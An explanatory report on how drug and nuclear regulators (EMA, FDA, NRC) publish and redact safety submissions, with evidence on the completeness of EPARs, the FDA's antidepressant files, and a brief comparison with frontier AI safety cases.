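# Public assessment reports and redacted summaries in drug and nuclear regulation, and what they offer frontier AI

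## What is published from a confidential safety submission, and who decides?

Before a company may sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, it has to persuade a regulator that the drug or reactor is safe enough. The evidence it submits, called a dossier, includes trial results, test reports, engineering calculations and details of the factory. Much of this is confidential. The regulator's experts question the company, the regulator decides, and some text is published. Outsiders, such as researchers, journalists, patient groups and rival companies' experts, have only the published text to work from. How far they can check the decision depends on which documents are published and who chose what to remove.

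The European Union eventually publishes a lot of information about the medicines it assesses. A company files its dossier with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Much of the dossier consists of clinical study reports, which are full accounts of single trials that companies write for regulators, often thousands of pages each with their appendices. Assessors send questions, the company answers, and EMA's committee for human medicines adopts an opinion. The European Commission then takes the legal decision. During the assessment, the public sees little beyond the committee's agendas and minutes and a monthly list of drug names and disease areas.

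After that, EMA publishes the documents on a timetable set out in its guide for the public (EMA, 2025). It releases a short summary of the opinion on the Friday after the committee meets. About two weeks after the Commission's decision, it publishes the European public assessment report (EPAR), a set of documents built around the committee's account of what it reviewed. The clinical study reports follow about two months after the decision.

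In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses the drug and decides what to publish. Under the federal drug statute, the FDA must post a summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the review needs redaction. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it has 30 days to post the approval package, which contains the reviews, letters and memoranda behind the decision. The summary review must record disagreements with the company and within the review team, and how the staff resolved them. Managers may not alter a reviewer's scientific review once it is final.

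### What each layer lets an outsider check

These documents fall into three layers: the dossier, the regulator's assessment of it, and a summary for general readers. Each works differently. Suppose a company reports that its pill cut heart attacks by a fifth in a trial of 8,000 people, 600 of whom dropped out before the end.

A statistician with the clinical study report can check whether the company chose heart attacks as its main outcome in advance. She can also recalculate the result under a less favorable assumption about the 600, and search the side-effect tables for serious events described in mild terms. Such re-analysis can prove the regulator wrong as well as the company.

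With only the public assessment report, she can't redo the calculations. She can see whether the assessors worried about the dropouts, what the company replied and why the committee accepted the reply, and she may find the reasoning weak. That is a useful check, but it only covers problems the assessors noticed. If they missed the dropouts, their report probably won't mention them, and she has no way of finding out.

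A reader learns from a summary that the regulator thinks a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients at a particular dose. She can hold the regulator to that conclusion later, but she can't test it from the summary alone.

For a new medicine, EMA normally publishes a question-and-answer overview in all official EU languages, the assessment report with any dissenting committee members' views annexed, and the clinical study reports from the applicant's dossier. It publishes only part of that dossier. Its list of publications also includes the main body of the plan for managing the drug's risks, but no manufacturing file.

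### The grounds for withholding

European and American law allow part of a submission to be withheld for much the same four reasons. The EU's are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), which covers documents that EU bodies receive as well as those they write. The American ones are in the Freedom of Information Act (GovInfo).

Commercial confidentiality is the most important ground for withholding information about drugs. It clearly covers trade secrets, such as a production recipe, but both laws protect much more. The EU protects "commercial interests", including intellectual property, and the US protects confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from someone else. These categories are broad enough that a company can describe a trial design, a choice of comparison drug or an awkward result as commercially sensitive.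 How much harm the company must show differs between legal systems. In the US, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the Supreme Court held in 2019 that information can count as confidential without any showing of competitive harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that protecting personal data is a valid ground for redaction, and EMA requires companies to anonymise trial reports before publication. But someone re-analysing a trial may need the ages, dates and rare diagnoses that can identify patients.

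Security concerns seldom arise in drug submissions but arise constantly in reactor submissions, which may describe guards, barriers and the control of nuclear material. The US rule on nuclear records treats such details as commercial information when no stronger secrecy label applies, so the categories of security and commercial confidentiality overlap.

The last ground for withholding is unfinished deliberation. Officials want to argue freely and without outside pressure before they decide. EU bodies must refuse a document on an undecided matter if its release would seriously undermine their decision-making. They must refuse some internal opinions on the same test even after the decision. The American privilege for internal deliberations lapses once a record is 25 years old. BioCentury's *EMA releases policy on document access* reported that EMA opened company dossiers to requests only for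 completed procedures and excluded internal notes. An unchanged dossier may therefore be off limits during a procedure and open to requests after it ends.

The four grounds do not have equal force. *Anaemic existence of the overriding public interest in disclosure* explains that EU institutions must refuse disclosure where the security or privacy ground applies. Commercial interests and unfinished deliberation give way to an overriding public interest in disclosure, though the paper's title suggests that this override is weak in practice. The EU exceptions generally last at most 30 years, but those for privacy and commercial interests can continue beyond that. American agencies may withhold information only where they reasonably foresee harm to the interest that the exemption protects, or where another law forbids release.

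### Who proposes the cuts and who approves them

Companies usually propose what to redact, and regulators decide. *Preparation of an initial European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)* (Kieffer, 2012) sets out EMA's procedure for the EPAR. The company has 15 days to mark what it considers confidential in the committee's report and give reasons, and EMA staff then accept or contest each proposal. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2017) describes a similar exchange for trial reports, using a form with one column for the company's justification and others for the agency's assessment of it. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies, asked why certain passages had been removed from documents. EMA answered that it was responsible for deciding on redactions, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*.

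The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks more of the company. Its rule, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* in the online federal code (eCFR), makes final records public by default. A company that wants commercial material withheld must ask when it files, mark the pages, and attach an affidavit in which a senior company official states the specific harm that disclosure would do. If the company forgets the markings, the NRC may publish the material. Even if the claim is sound, the NRC must weigh it against the public's right to know the basis of the decision, and it can release a passage that it accepts is a trade secret.

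A regulator's power to make the final decision matters less if its staff don't have time to use it. The company knows its own material and draws up the list that everyone else works from. In Kieffer's procedure, EMA staff have about a week to check that list, plus a few days for disputes. A regulator in that position will probably catch an absurd claim, but will find it harder to catch a plausible one that happens to hide a weakness.

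### Redaction and summary

A redaction removes marked passages from a document and leaves the rest as its author wrote it. A summary is a new, shorter text written for publication, and its reader cannot tell what the writer left out.

The US Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts of a record. The agency must also indicate how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible. Someone reading a dosing table can then see that two rows were removed on commercial grounds, and can ask for them or go to court. But she still can't tell from the marks whether the conclusion depends on those rows. For that she would need a redaction statement, a published note recording what kind of material is missing, on what ground, and whether the conclusions rest on it.

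A reader can't tell from a summary whether the writer left out an unfavourable trial. Summaries are still useful because patients can read them, translators can handle them, and they can describe in general terms a sensitive test that would be blacked out on a redacted page. Summaries and redaction also work well together. For environmental filings on nuclear plants, the rule in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information* calls for a company that wants material withheld to supply a non-proprietary summary of its general content, so the reader at least learns what sort of material is missing.

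EMA's assessment report falls between the two forms. In the procedure Kieffer describes, the company may suggest alternative wording as well as deletions. Committee members receive a draft that shows each change and the reason for it. Staff then accept all the changes and delete the comments to produce a clean text for publication. Readers learn from the front page that commercially confidential information has been removed, but they may be unable to tell where.

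### Publication by default and release on request

EMA's *Guide on access to unpublished documents* (2014) separates proactive disclosure, where the agency publishes without being asked, from reactive disclosure, where it answers a request. The law requires proactive disclosure of the assessment report. EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, a training text for patients, quotes the provision, which requires EMA to publish the report "immediately", after deleting commercially confidential information, and to include a summary the public can understand. National regulators in the EU have a similar duty for the medicines they authorise themselves.

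Most other documents are released only on request. Any EU citizen or resident may request them without giving a reason, and the institution has 15 working days to answer, or 30 in exceptional cases. It normally consults the company first. A requester who is refused can ask the institution to reconsider, and after that go to court or to the Ombudsman. American law also leaves much of the drug dossier to be released on request. Barring extraordinary circumstances, safety and effectiveness data become available at certain points, such as when the company has abandoned the application or when the FDA approves, or could have approved, the first generic copy.

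Publication by default gives everyone the same text on a predictable date. Because release on request serves people who already know what to ask for and can wait, the EU regulation also requires institutions to keep a public register of their documents. The FDA statute combines the two approaches for drugs without a new active ingredient. The agency need not post the approval package for such a drug at once, but it must put the package online within 30 days of the third request for it.

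Default publication can also be less secure than it seems, because it may depend partly on agency policy rather than law. EMA's *Transparency* page lists the release of companies' clinical data, which began in October 2016 and permits re-analysis, among the things the agency has chosen to do beyond the legal minimum.

Courts can overrule the regulators named in this table.

| Document | Who writes it | Who proposes redactions | Who has the last word | When it appears |
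|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dossier (EU) | Company | Company, when EMA consults it | EMA | On request, after the procedure ends |
| Clinical study reports (EU) | Company | Company | EMA | About 2 months after the Commission's decision |
| Public assessment report, in the EPAR | EMA's committee | Company | EMA | About 2 weeks after the decision |
| Medicine overview, in the EPAR | EMA | Nobody: it is a summary | EMA | About 2 weeks after the decision |
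| Approval package (US) | Mostly FDA reviewers | FDA | FDA | 30 days after approval, or after a third request |
| Two-version filing (US nuclear): a full document plus a public version with the cuts marked | Company | Company, by affidavit | NRC | By default, as part of the NRC's public records |
| Frontier AI safety case | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Usually when the developer chooses, if at all |

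### Safety cases and frontier AI

The term "safety case" in the table's last row comes from older industries, including nuclear power. It means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assume the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In their sketch for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to break the system, and the scope defines who may use the model and how. An outsider would want to check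 each of these, but some of the evidence may be commercially valuable or dangerous to publish. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful at present for companies' internal decisions. They imagined developers later sharing them with third parties and publishing them in an unspecified format. Some laws now require AI developers to disclose safety information, but the developer still usually writes the argument, chooses the redactions and publishes the result itself, with no equivalent of the EMA or the NRC to reject a weak claim of confidentiality.

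## How is a European public assessment report made, and how much does it tell the reader?

EMA's committee writes its assessment report to decide about a medicine, and the public later gets an edited copy. Refused medicines get an EPAR too. Article 13(3) of Regulation 726/2004, which EUPATI quotes, covers the report that the committee itself drew up, so the central document is not written for outsiders. What they can learn from it depends on which doubts the assessors kept in their final draft and what the company persuaded EMA to remove.

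### From the first review to the published text

Two committee members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead the assessment with help from experts at national regulators. Their critical report is due on day 80, and EMA's template for it, *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), is 109 pages long. The report also serves as the draft list of questions, which the committee adopts on day 120 and the company must then answer. Under accelerated assessment, the deadlines are days 60 and 90. Taams, Herberts and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties about the benefit-risk balance of oncology medicines*, give the length of the whole assessment as 210 days, or 150 if accelerated. The clock stops while the company prepares its answers.

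*A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, by Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues, several of whom work at EMA, explains that assessors share their draft reports with the applicant company during the review and revise them as it goes on. It also says that assessors should keep the sections on uncertainties current and leave out any doubt they have already resolved, an instruction that matters a good deal to outsiders.

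In the earlier invented example of a heart pill with 600 dropouts, the assessors might ask on day 120 for an analysis that treats every dropout as a failure. If the pill still shows a benefit, the doubt can be removed from the list of uncertainties before anyone outside sees it. That suits a doctor who wants to know what is still uncertain, but it is less useful to a statistician who wants to check whether the assessors were right to be satisfied. She may find the exchange in the report's longer scientific discussion, but she can't count on it. According to *Strategy for communicating benefit-risk decisions*, the public version is an extract from a fuller report, which would have included the company's answers to EMA's queries.

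*Regulatory Information and Guidance on Biosimilars and Their Use Across Europe* draws on interviews about biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. The interviewees valued the EPAR but thought that using it took an ability to "read between the lines". They wanted assessors to explain in more depth why they had found something acceptable.

After the committee votes in favour, EMA publishes its short summary. The agency says it also issues a press release for medicines that may meet an unmet need or change clinical practice (EMA, 2021). The exchange over the company's proposed deletions takes place after that.

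Companies care most about protecting the way they make a medicine. HMA/EMA (2024), a guidance document from the national agencies and EMA, sorts confidential information by the part of the dossier where it appears. When the agencies consulted on a draft, the European industry federation, EFPIA (2024), asked them to exempt the entire manufacturing module from access requests. It said companies regard anything about the manufacturing process as confidential, including the formulation and the methods for testing it. EFPIA also noted that the draft had dropped a sentence applying the same redaction principles to assessment reports, which was in the older guidance, and asked whether the new guidance still covered those reports.

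Such deletions probably matter little to an outsider who wants to know whether a trial was sound, but they would matter much more to someone investigating a contaminated or unstable product.

EMA keeps adding to an EPAR after authorisation. When the Commission approves a change, EMA publishes the committee's report on it, and it may also publish the report when a change is refused. Updates don't necessarily improve the content. *Timely updates to the Summary of Product Characteristics* cites a review of 534 product summaries for doctors on EMA's website. On average, 5.7 years had passed since authorisation and companies had updated the texts more than nine times. Yet the information on pregnancy and breastfeeding had not improved, and nearly 60% of the summaries contained no recommendation on use.

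### Inside the report

EMA's *What we publish on medicines and when* lists the assessment report alongside an overview for the public, the product information and a list of the authorised presentations. The product information consists of the summary of product characteristics, which is a reference text for doctors, and the leaflet in the packet. According to *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), the company drafts both parts and the regulator approves them, while EMA's own medical writers draft the overview, which assessors and patient representatives then review.

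The assessment report itself starts with the history of the procedure. It then covers the medicine's quality, the laboratory and animal studies, and the clinical trials, and ends with the balance of benefits and risks and the committee's recommendations.

The benefit-risk chapter took its present shape in 2011, after a project led by L. Phillips of the London School of Economics. It follows a decision-making checklist called PrOACT-URL. Assessors define the problem and the objectives, name the alternatives, estimate the consequences of each, and consider the trade-offs. They then consider uncertainty, attitudes to risk, and consistency with similar past decisions. The chapter presents this analysis in sections on favourable effects and their uncertainties, and matching sections on unfavourable effects. It also includes an effects table and a discussion of how much each effect matters.

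*Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* found that the EPAR does not explicitly record how much weight assessors gave to each benefit and risk, or why they considered some effects and not others. Two experts could accept every number in the effects table and still disagree about approval. They would have trouble locating their disagreement with the committee, because the committee did not write down how much harm it would accept for a given benefit.

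A passage from the 2022 report on Breyanzi, a cell therapy for lymphoma, shows how the chapter is written. In an extract that Taams and colleagues reproduce, the assessors noted that responses had lasted longer in an American study than in a European one. They wrote that they did not completely understand why, and that with so few patients the difference could be chance. The passage is candid, and it is useful because it names both studies, so an outsider can look for them. But the assessors gave no figures for the gap there and did not state what anyone would do about it. The clean text also would not show whether the company had got the passage reworded.

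### How completely does it report the trials?

Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani (2011), in *EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports*, complained that EPARs documented phase III studies poorly and inconsistently. This is a serious charge because approval usually rests on these large late trials. They also described the EPAR as "written in agreement with the industry", which is a bit harsh because EMA has the last word, though the company reads the drafts and proposes the cuts. Earlier critics had asked for EPARs to include whether the committee had split, why the minority objected, and what other regulators had decided. EMA said it welcomed the criticism, according to Scrip's *EMA’s Pott welcomes panning of under par EPARs*. It now annexes the views of dissenting members, which meets one of those requests.

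Measuring a report's completeness requires a fuller document on the same trial. German law has produced such documents since 2011. A company launching a new drug in Germany must submit all its evidence that the drug improves on existing treatment, and the country's assessment institute, IQWiG, publishes an appraisal that draws on unpublished trial reports. *Study Claims German Dossier Requirements Could Improve Open Access to Trial Data* (Mezher, 2015) describes what IQWiG's researchers found when they compared these German documents with the other public sources for 15 drugs and 22 trials.

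The German documents were about 90% complete. EPARs contained the methods about half the time and full results in less than a third of cases. Journal articles did better, with methods in 67% of cases and full results in 41%, even though the regulator had the whole dossier. This is probably because assessors write to justify a decision, which depends on only a few of the outcomes that a researcher pooling several trials wants.

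The gap was a particular problem when EMA had approved a drug for only some of the patients in a trial, because doctors need the results for that group and conventional public sources often lacked them.

The sample was small, and IQWiG was comparing its own product with everyone else's. The dossiers also date from 2011 to early 2013, before EMA began to publish clinical study reports, so readers today may be able to find the missing numbers in those reports. Still, the German documents show that a legal duty can make far more trial detail public than an EPAR contains. In PMLive's *German drug cost containment system ‘aids data transparency’*, IQWiG's director went further, saying that companies' trial reports could be published almost in full without harming the companies. This was his opinion, as the study had measured only how complete the documents were and not whether publication caused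 commercial harm.

An earlier IQWiG study, *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013), is often cited in the same argument, although it did not examine EPARs. It covered 101 trials for which companies had provided the full clinical study report, and 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for journal articles and trial registries combined. For deaths, the study reports were complete on all 92 outcomes and the public sources on 49. Fifteen of the trials had no public report.

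Companies had supplied these reports voluntarily and had not provided full ones for another 167 trials, so the sample may make them look better than they are. The study does establish that information was lost after the companies had collected the data and written them up for regulators, when someone chose what to publish. An EPAR also involves choosing what to publish, but the choice is made by a regulator with different motives.

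In 2012 the assessors themselves also had limited data. According to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*, companies sent EMA mainly text and aggregate results from their own statistical analysis, whereas the FDA asked for data on each patient. An EPAR from that period therefore gave an assessor's view of a company's analysis.

Reporting has remained patchy since the 2011 template. Meregaglia, Malandrini and colleagues (2023), in *The Assessment of Patient-Reported Outcomes for the Authorisation of Medicines in Europe*, searched the EPARs of 497 medicines authorised between 2017 and 2022 for questionnaires and scales on which patients rate their own symptoms or quality of life. They found 816 uses, and in 229 of these the assessors named the questionnaire without specifying what it was meant to measure.

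### How do assessors write about doubt?

EMA has never formally defined an uncertainty. It asks assessors for the key ones that bear directly on the benefit-risk balance, and gives examples such as imprecise estimates or weak study design. *A Natural Language Processing Approach towards Harmonized Communication of Uncertainties* (2024), a study from Utrecht University and the Dutch medicines regulator, started from the premise that the uncertainty sections of EPARs differ substantially in wording, length and detail, even though they cover a limited set of recurring topics. It extracted 13,105 sentences from these sections in 553 EPARs and used a language model to group them by meaning into 26 clusters, two of which were noise.

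Taams and colleagues, from the same two institutions and EMA, read the sections themselves for all 121 cancer medicines with a new active substance and a complete dossier that the EU authorised from 2011 to 2022. They counted 800 uncertainties, of which about half concerned safety and 40% efficacy. The median per medicine was six, with a range from none to 23.

Cell and gene therapies had a median of eight. Medicines with a conditional authorisation, which the EU grants on less complete data when the need is pressing, had a median of seven. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that assessors write down more doubts when the evidence is thinner. Medicines authorised from 2019 to 2022 also had a median of seven, but the count doesn't show whether evidence had become weaker or assessors had become more forthcoming.

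Zafiropoulos and colleagues also counted uncertainties, and found 263 in 64 cancer EPARs from 2011 to 2017. That is about four per report, compared with between six and seven for Taams and colleagues, whose sample ran to 2022. The more recent medicines in that sample probably explain some of the difference, but each team also had to make its own rule for where one uncertainty ends and the next begins, because EMA hadn't supplied one.

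The bigger problem in the passages that Zafiropoulos and colleagues read was that assessors described doubts inconsistently. Some named a deficiency, such as the lack of a randomised trial, while others gave only the consequence (efficacy is unknown) or the remedy (more data needed). A reader told only that survival is uncertain doesn't learn why, how uncertain it is, or what happens next.

Their proposed fix is a four-part form:

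- **Cause:** what in the data gives rise to the doubt.
- **Aspect:** what the doubt is about, for instance long-term safety.
- **Type:** whether information is insufficient, unreliable, conflicting or of unclear relevance.
- **Strategy:** whether the regulator will reduce the uncertainty, say with a further study, or accept it and perhaps add a warning.

The Breyanzi passage does fairly well on this form. It gives the cause (a difference between two studies), the aspect (how long responses last) and the type (conflicting information), but no strategy. An outsider could run the same check on any EPAR in a few minutes and use the blanks to decide what to ask EMA. The form has had little testing so far. Two experienced assessors found it generally understandable and relevant, but both are co-authors of the paper.

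### Do the doubts reach doctors and patients?

Few patients will open an assessment report, and most interviewees in the biosimilars study thought individual doctors wouldn't either. Patients and doctors depend on the shorter documents in the bundle. Davis and colleagues tested whether those documents include the assessors' doubts. For the 29 cancer drugs that the EU first authorised from 2017 to 2019, which had 32 approved uses in total, they compared each assessment report with the doctors' summary, the public overview and the patient leaflet.

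The assessment reports openly recorded assessors' doubts about whether the evidence of benefit was reliable or clinically relevant for 31 of the 32 uses. For eight uses, the assessors could not reach a consensus that the benefits outweighed the risks. For 23, nobody had shown that the drug lengthened life or improved quality of life, and approval was based on indirect measures such as tumour shrinkage.

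The table gives the number of uses, out of 32, for which each shorter document contained the information.

| Information | Doctors' summary | Public overview | Patient leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full results on the trial's main measure of benefit | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence that the drug extended life | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence that it improved quality of life | 8 | 0 | 0 |

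The results for the overviews are the most troubling, because EMA writes them itself. Four overviews dealt with survival, and in each case the drug had extended it. Three more left out a survival benefit that the trials had shown, and the remaining 25 didn't say that there was no evidence of one. The shorter documents rarely mentioned the assessors' specific worries about how companies had designed and run the trials, apart from some concerns about whether results would hold for other patients.

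Tecentriq (atezolizumab), authorised in 2017 for advanced cancer of the urinary tract, shows how much information can be lost before it reaches the reader. For patients who could not take the standard chemotherapy drug cisplatin, approval relied on a trial with no comparison group, and the response rates looked worse than those in historical data. For patients who had already had chemotherapy, a randomised trial designed to show longer survival failed to do so. The assessors wrote of "substantial uncertainties" about efficacy and could not agree on approval, and the committee required the company to submit results from a further randomised trial.

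In the overview, EMA's writers instead said that patients in the failed trial had lived "slightly longer" on Tecentriq, 8.6 months compared with 8, although the difference could be due to chance. This is true, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the trial had missed its main goal. The leaflet had only a line about how the drug helps the immune system fight the cancer.

The doctors' summary can also omit important information. Besremi treats polycythaemia vera, a rare blood cancer. Its main trial missed the investigators' preset target. The drug succeeded only on another measure, and only with a margin that had been widened from 10% to 20% after the fact. The margin is how much worse than the existing treatment the drug could be and still count as no worse. The assessment report included all of this, but the doctors' summary and the overview omitted both the negative result and the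 wider margin.

Davis and colleagues had to judge what counted as misleading, and they studied only one disease area over three years. But the omissions concern matters about which patients already tend to be too hopeful. In a presentation on the subject, Davis cited a survey of 1,193 people with metastatic cancer, in which about 70% of those with lung cancer and about 80% of those with colorectal cancer wrongly believed that chemotherapy might cure them.

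Outside cancer the pattern is similar, though easier to defend. In *From clinical trials to informing clinical decision-making*, Sauchelli, Levy and colleagues (2025) looked at 140 uses of non-cancer medicines recommended from 2018 to 2022. Assessment reports contained patients' own ratings for 98 of them, and the product information mentioned such ratings for 64. Some of the authors work for AbbVie, a drug company that would benefit from more favourable statements in these texts. EMA may have kept weak claims out, since only one use in nine got a statement where the main trial had no comparison group. Yet the product information for 60 of the 64 included a statement that the drug had helped, and just two reported that it had made no difference, which a doctor would also want to know.

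### What EMA has mended, and what would need a new law

Interviewees in the biosimilars study found newer EPARs more detailed and better structured than older ones, largely because of the 2011 template. Before it, assessors had no separate sections for listing their doubts, so studies like those from Utrecht would have had little to count. But in October 2025 Zafiropoulos and colleagues wrote that EMA still lacked detailed guidance on describing uncertainties. Prescrire, an independent drug bulletin, had questioned more bluntly in *New drugs* (2020) whether EMA gives patients the information they need to make informed choices.

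The leaflets have changed least, and *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes European ones as still lacking information on benefits and uncertainties. EU law requires a leaflet to cover side effects. It allows a non-promotional description of benefits, but regulators can't force a company to include one. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed new rules for EU-wide authorisation and for EMA itself. The Commission's explanation, in EU Monitor's *Toelichting bij COM(2023)193* (2023), names patients' access to medicines and security of supply as growing concerns.

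The overview is much easier to change, because EMA writes it to its own template and has revised the format several times. Davis and colleagues suggest that overviews of cancer drugs include a short box of facts on benefit, and point out that EMA could amend the template without new legislation.

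## What does the FDA release when it approves a drug, and what have outsiders found in it?

For many years the FDA published something closer to its staff's working papers than to the agreed committee view in an EPAR. When it approved a new drug, it posted separate reviews by the physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists who had examined the application, along with memos in which their managers explained the decision. Outsiders have mostly used these papers to check what companies tell doctors in medical journals. In the best-known case, researchers found that antidepressants looked about a third more effective in journals than in the FDA's files. Since 2019, the FDA has been replacing the separate reviews with a single document that the whole team writes together. Critics say the joint document hides how individual reviewers reasoned.

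### What the approval package contains

In 2007, Congress required the FDA to publish the package. *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) traces the law to a series of regulatory failures, including the handling of the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra. The statute, in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, sets the 48-hour and 30-day deadlines and specifies what the package must contain.

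The package must include the documents that FDA staff wrote during the review, some papers from the drug's development, and the labelling that the company submitted. It also includes a decision document from the director of the review division and the director of the office above it. A director who disagrees with the summary review must write a separate one. The package names the staff who took part in the decision and consented to be named. If the FDA had earlier turned the drug down, the package also includes the letter explaining why.

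In a traditional package, each discipline wrote its own review. According to Herder and colleagues, these reviews include information that journal articles leave out, such as details of trial protocols, complete sets of outcomes and side effects, and each reviewer's opinion on whether the FDA should approve the drug. The reviews also include both the company's analysis and the FDA's own analysis of the same data, which the FDA can do because companies send it their raw data. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who used to review drugs for the agency, has explained that its statisticians check whether they can reproduce the company's findings. In 2012, EMA's assessors generally lacked raw data.

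For the invented heart pill, an approval package might give the company's estimate of the benefit and the FDA statistician's estimate under a harsher assumption about the 600 dropouts. An outsider couldn't rerun either calculation, because the FDA doesn't publish the patient data. But she could compare the two estimates and judge whether the difference was large enough to worry her.

FDA staff make the redactions themselves. In *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (2025), Wicks and Butler, two lawyers who write about the agency, say the cuts can be substantial where a document deals with manufacturing, formulation or a company's future plans. According to the FDA's summary of a workshop it held in 2020, outside participants noted redactions in unexpected places, including the summary of clinical studies. They argued that the agency shouldn't withhold information about a drug's safety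 or efficacy on commercial grounds.

### How often do the reviewers disagree?

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched all 174 packages for novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. In 42 packages, they found staff disagreeing about whether to approve the drug, which patients it was for, or the terms of approval, which could be as minor as the wording of the label.

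For 12 drugs, the dispute was over whether to approve them at all. These included ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, and flibanserin, a treatment for low sexual desire in women. The FDA approved 11 of the 12 with a requirement for further study or a special plan to manage risks. These conditions may not reflect the dissenters' influence, because the FDA attaches them to many drugs, and MacGregor and colleagues did not report how often it did so when nobody had objected.

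Of 155 instances of disagreement, 137 were between different disciplines or involved managers, and 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. In one unusual case, involving the heart failure drug Entresto, a reviewer filed an unsolicited review whose conclusions the regular reviewers rejected, and the FDA published that review as well.

The count covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it misses every case where opponents of approval prevailed. It also includes only disagreements that staff wrote down. Even so, an outsider can learn more about how hard a decision was from the FDA's approval packages than from an EPAR, because EMA's annex of dissenting views contains no separate reviews in which a statistician argues with a physician.

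Outsiders can also compare many decisions to see whether the regulator is consistent. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on a study of 912 applications, of which 22 had gone through extra rounds of review mainly because the evidence of efficacy looked too weak. The FDA later approved seven of the 22 without new evidence, after reinterpreting what it already had. None of the decisions cited reasoning from an earlier one, so even if each was right, a company or patient group would struggle to predict the next.

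### What the antidepressant files showed

Researchers were using FDA reviews to check journal articles well before the 2007 law. Herder and colleagues describe an early example involving a trial of the painkiller celecoxib. The trial's published report, written by the manufacturer's employees and paid consultants, supported the claim that the drug caused fewer ulcer problems than two older painkillers. Independent researchers used the FDA's reviews to question that claim.

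Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) later did the same for a whole class of drugs in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They identified 74 placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's medical and statistical reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the companies when they couldn't find one.

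The comparison worked because the FDA's files, unlike journals, included trials regardless of their results and judged each one by a measurement chosen in advance. A company had to register with the agency every trial it meant to use in support of an application. The protocol had to fix the methods beforehand, including the primary outcome, which is the measurement that decides whether the trial has succeeded. The company then had to report the result on that outcome, whatever it was, and could not improve the verdict by picking a different measurement later.

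Few journal articles identified a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues used the first comparison of drug and placebo that each article reported, assuming readers would take it as the main result.

The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive, or 94%. Companies and their investigators had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the result on the original primary outcome. The other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

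To measure how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, the researchers calculated effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Neither the FDA reviews nor the articles consistently gave averages and standard deviations, so the researchers used an equivalent formula:

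g = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here g is the effect size, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on drug and placebo, and t is the test statistic, which can be worked out from the trial's p-value and total size. The researchers therefore needed only a p-value and two group sizes to recover the effect size. A regulator could black out most of a trial report and still leave this check possible. Where a review gave a result only as "not significant", the researchers had to use a cruder method.

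The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, and this variation may have done as much harm as the average inflation. Prozac and Zoloft both had an effect size of 0.26 in the FDA's data, but in the journals Prozac had 0.29 and Zoloft 0.42. A doctor comparing the two drugs from the published trials would have seen a difference that came from selective reporting.

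Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the researchers pooled its trials, so the study didn't show that the FDA had approved useless drugs. It used the agency's verdicts as the standard of truth, so it couldn't have detected an FDA mistake about a particular trial. It also didn't cover side effects. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in print in some form. They couldn't tell whether companies had held results back or journals had rejected them.

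### Did reporting improve?

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013. The table compares their results with those for the older drugs.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
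| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 2022 paper gives a slightly different count for the older drugs, four of 37. By that count, accurate reporting improved from 11% to 47%. The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

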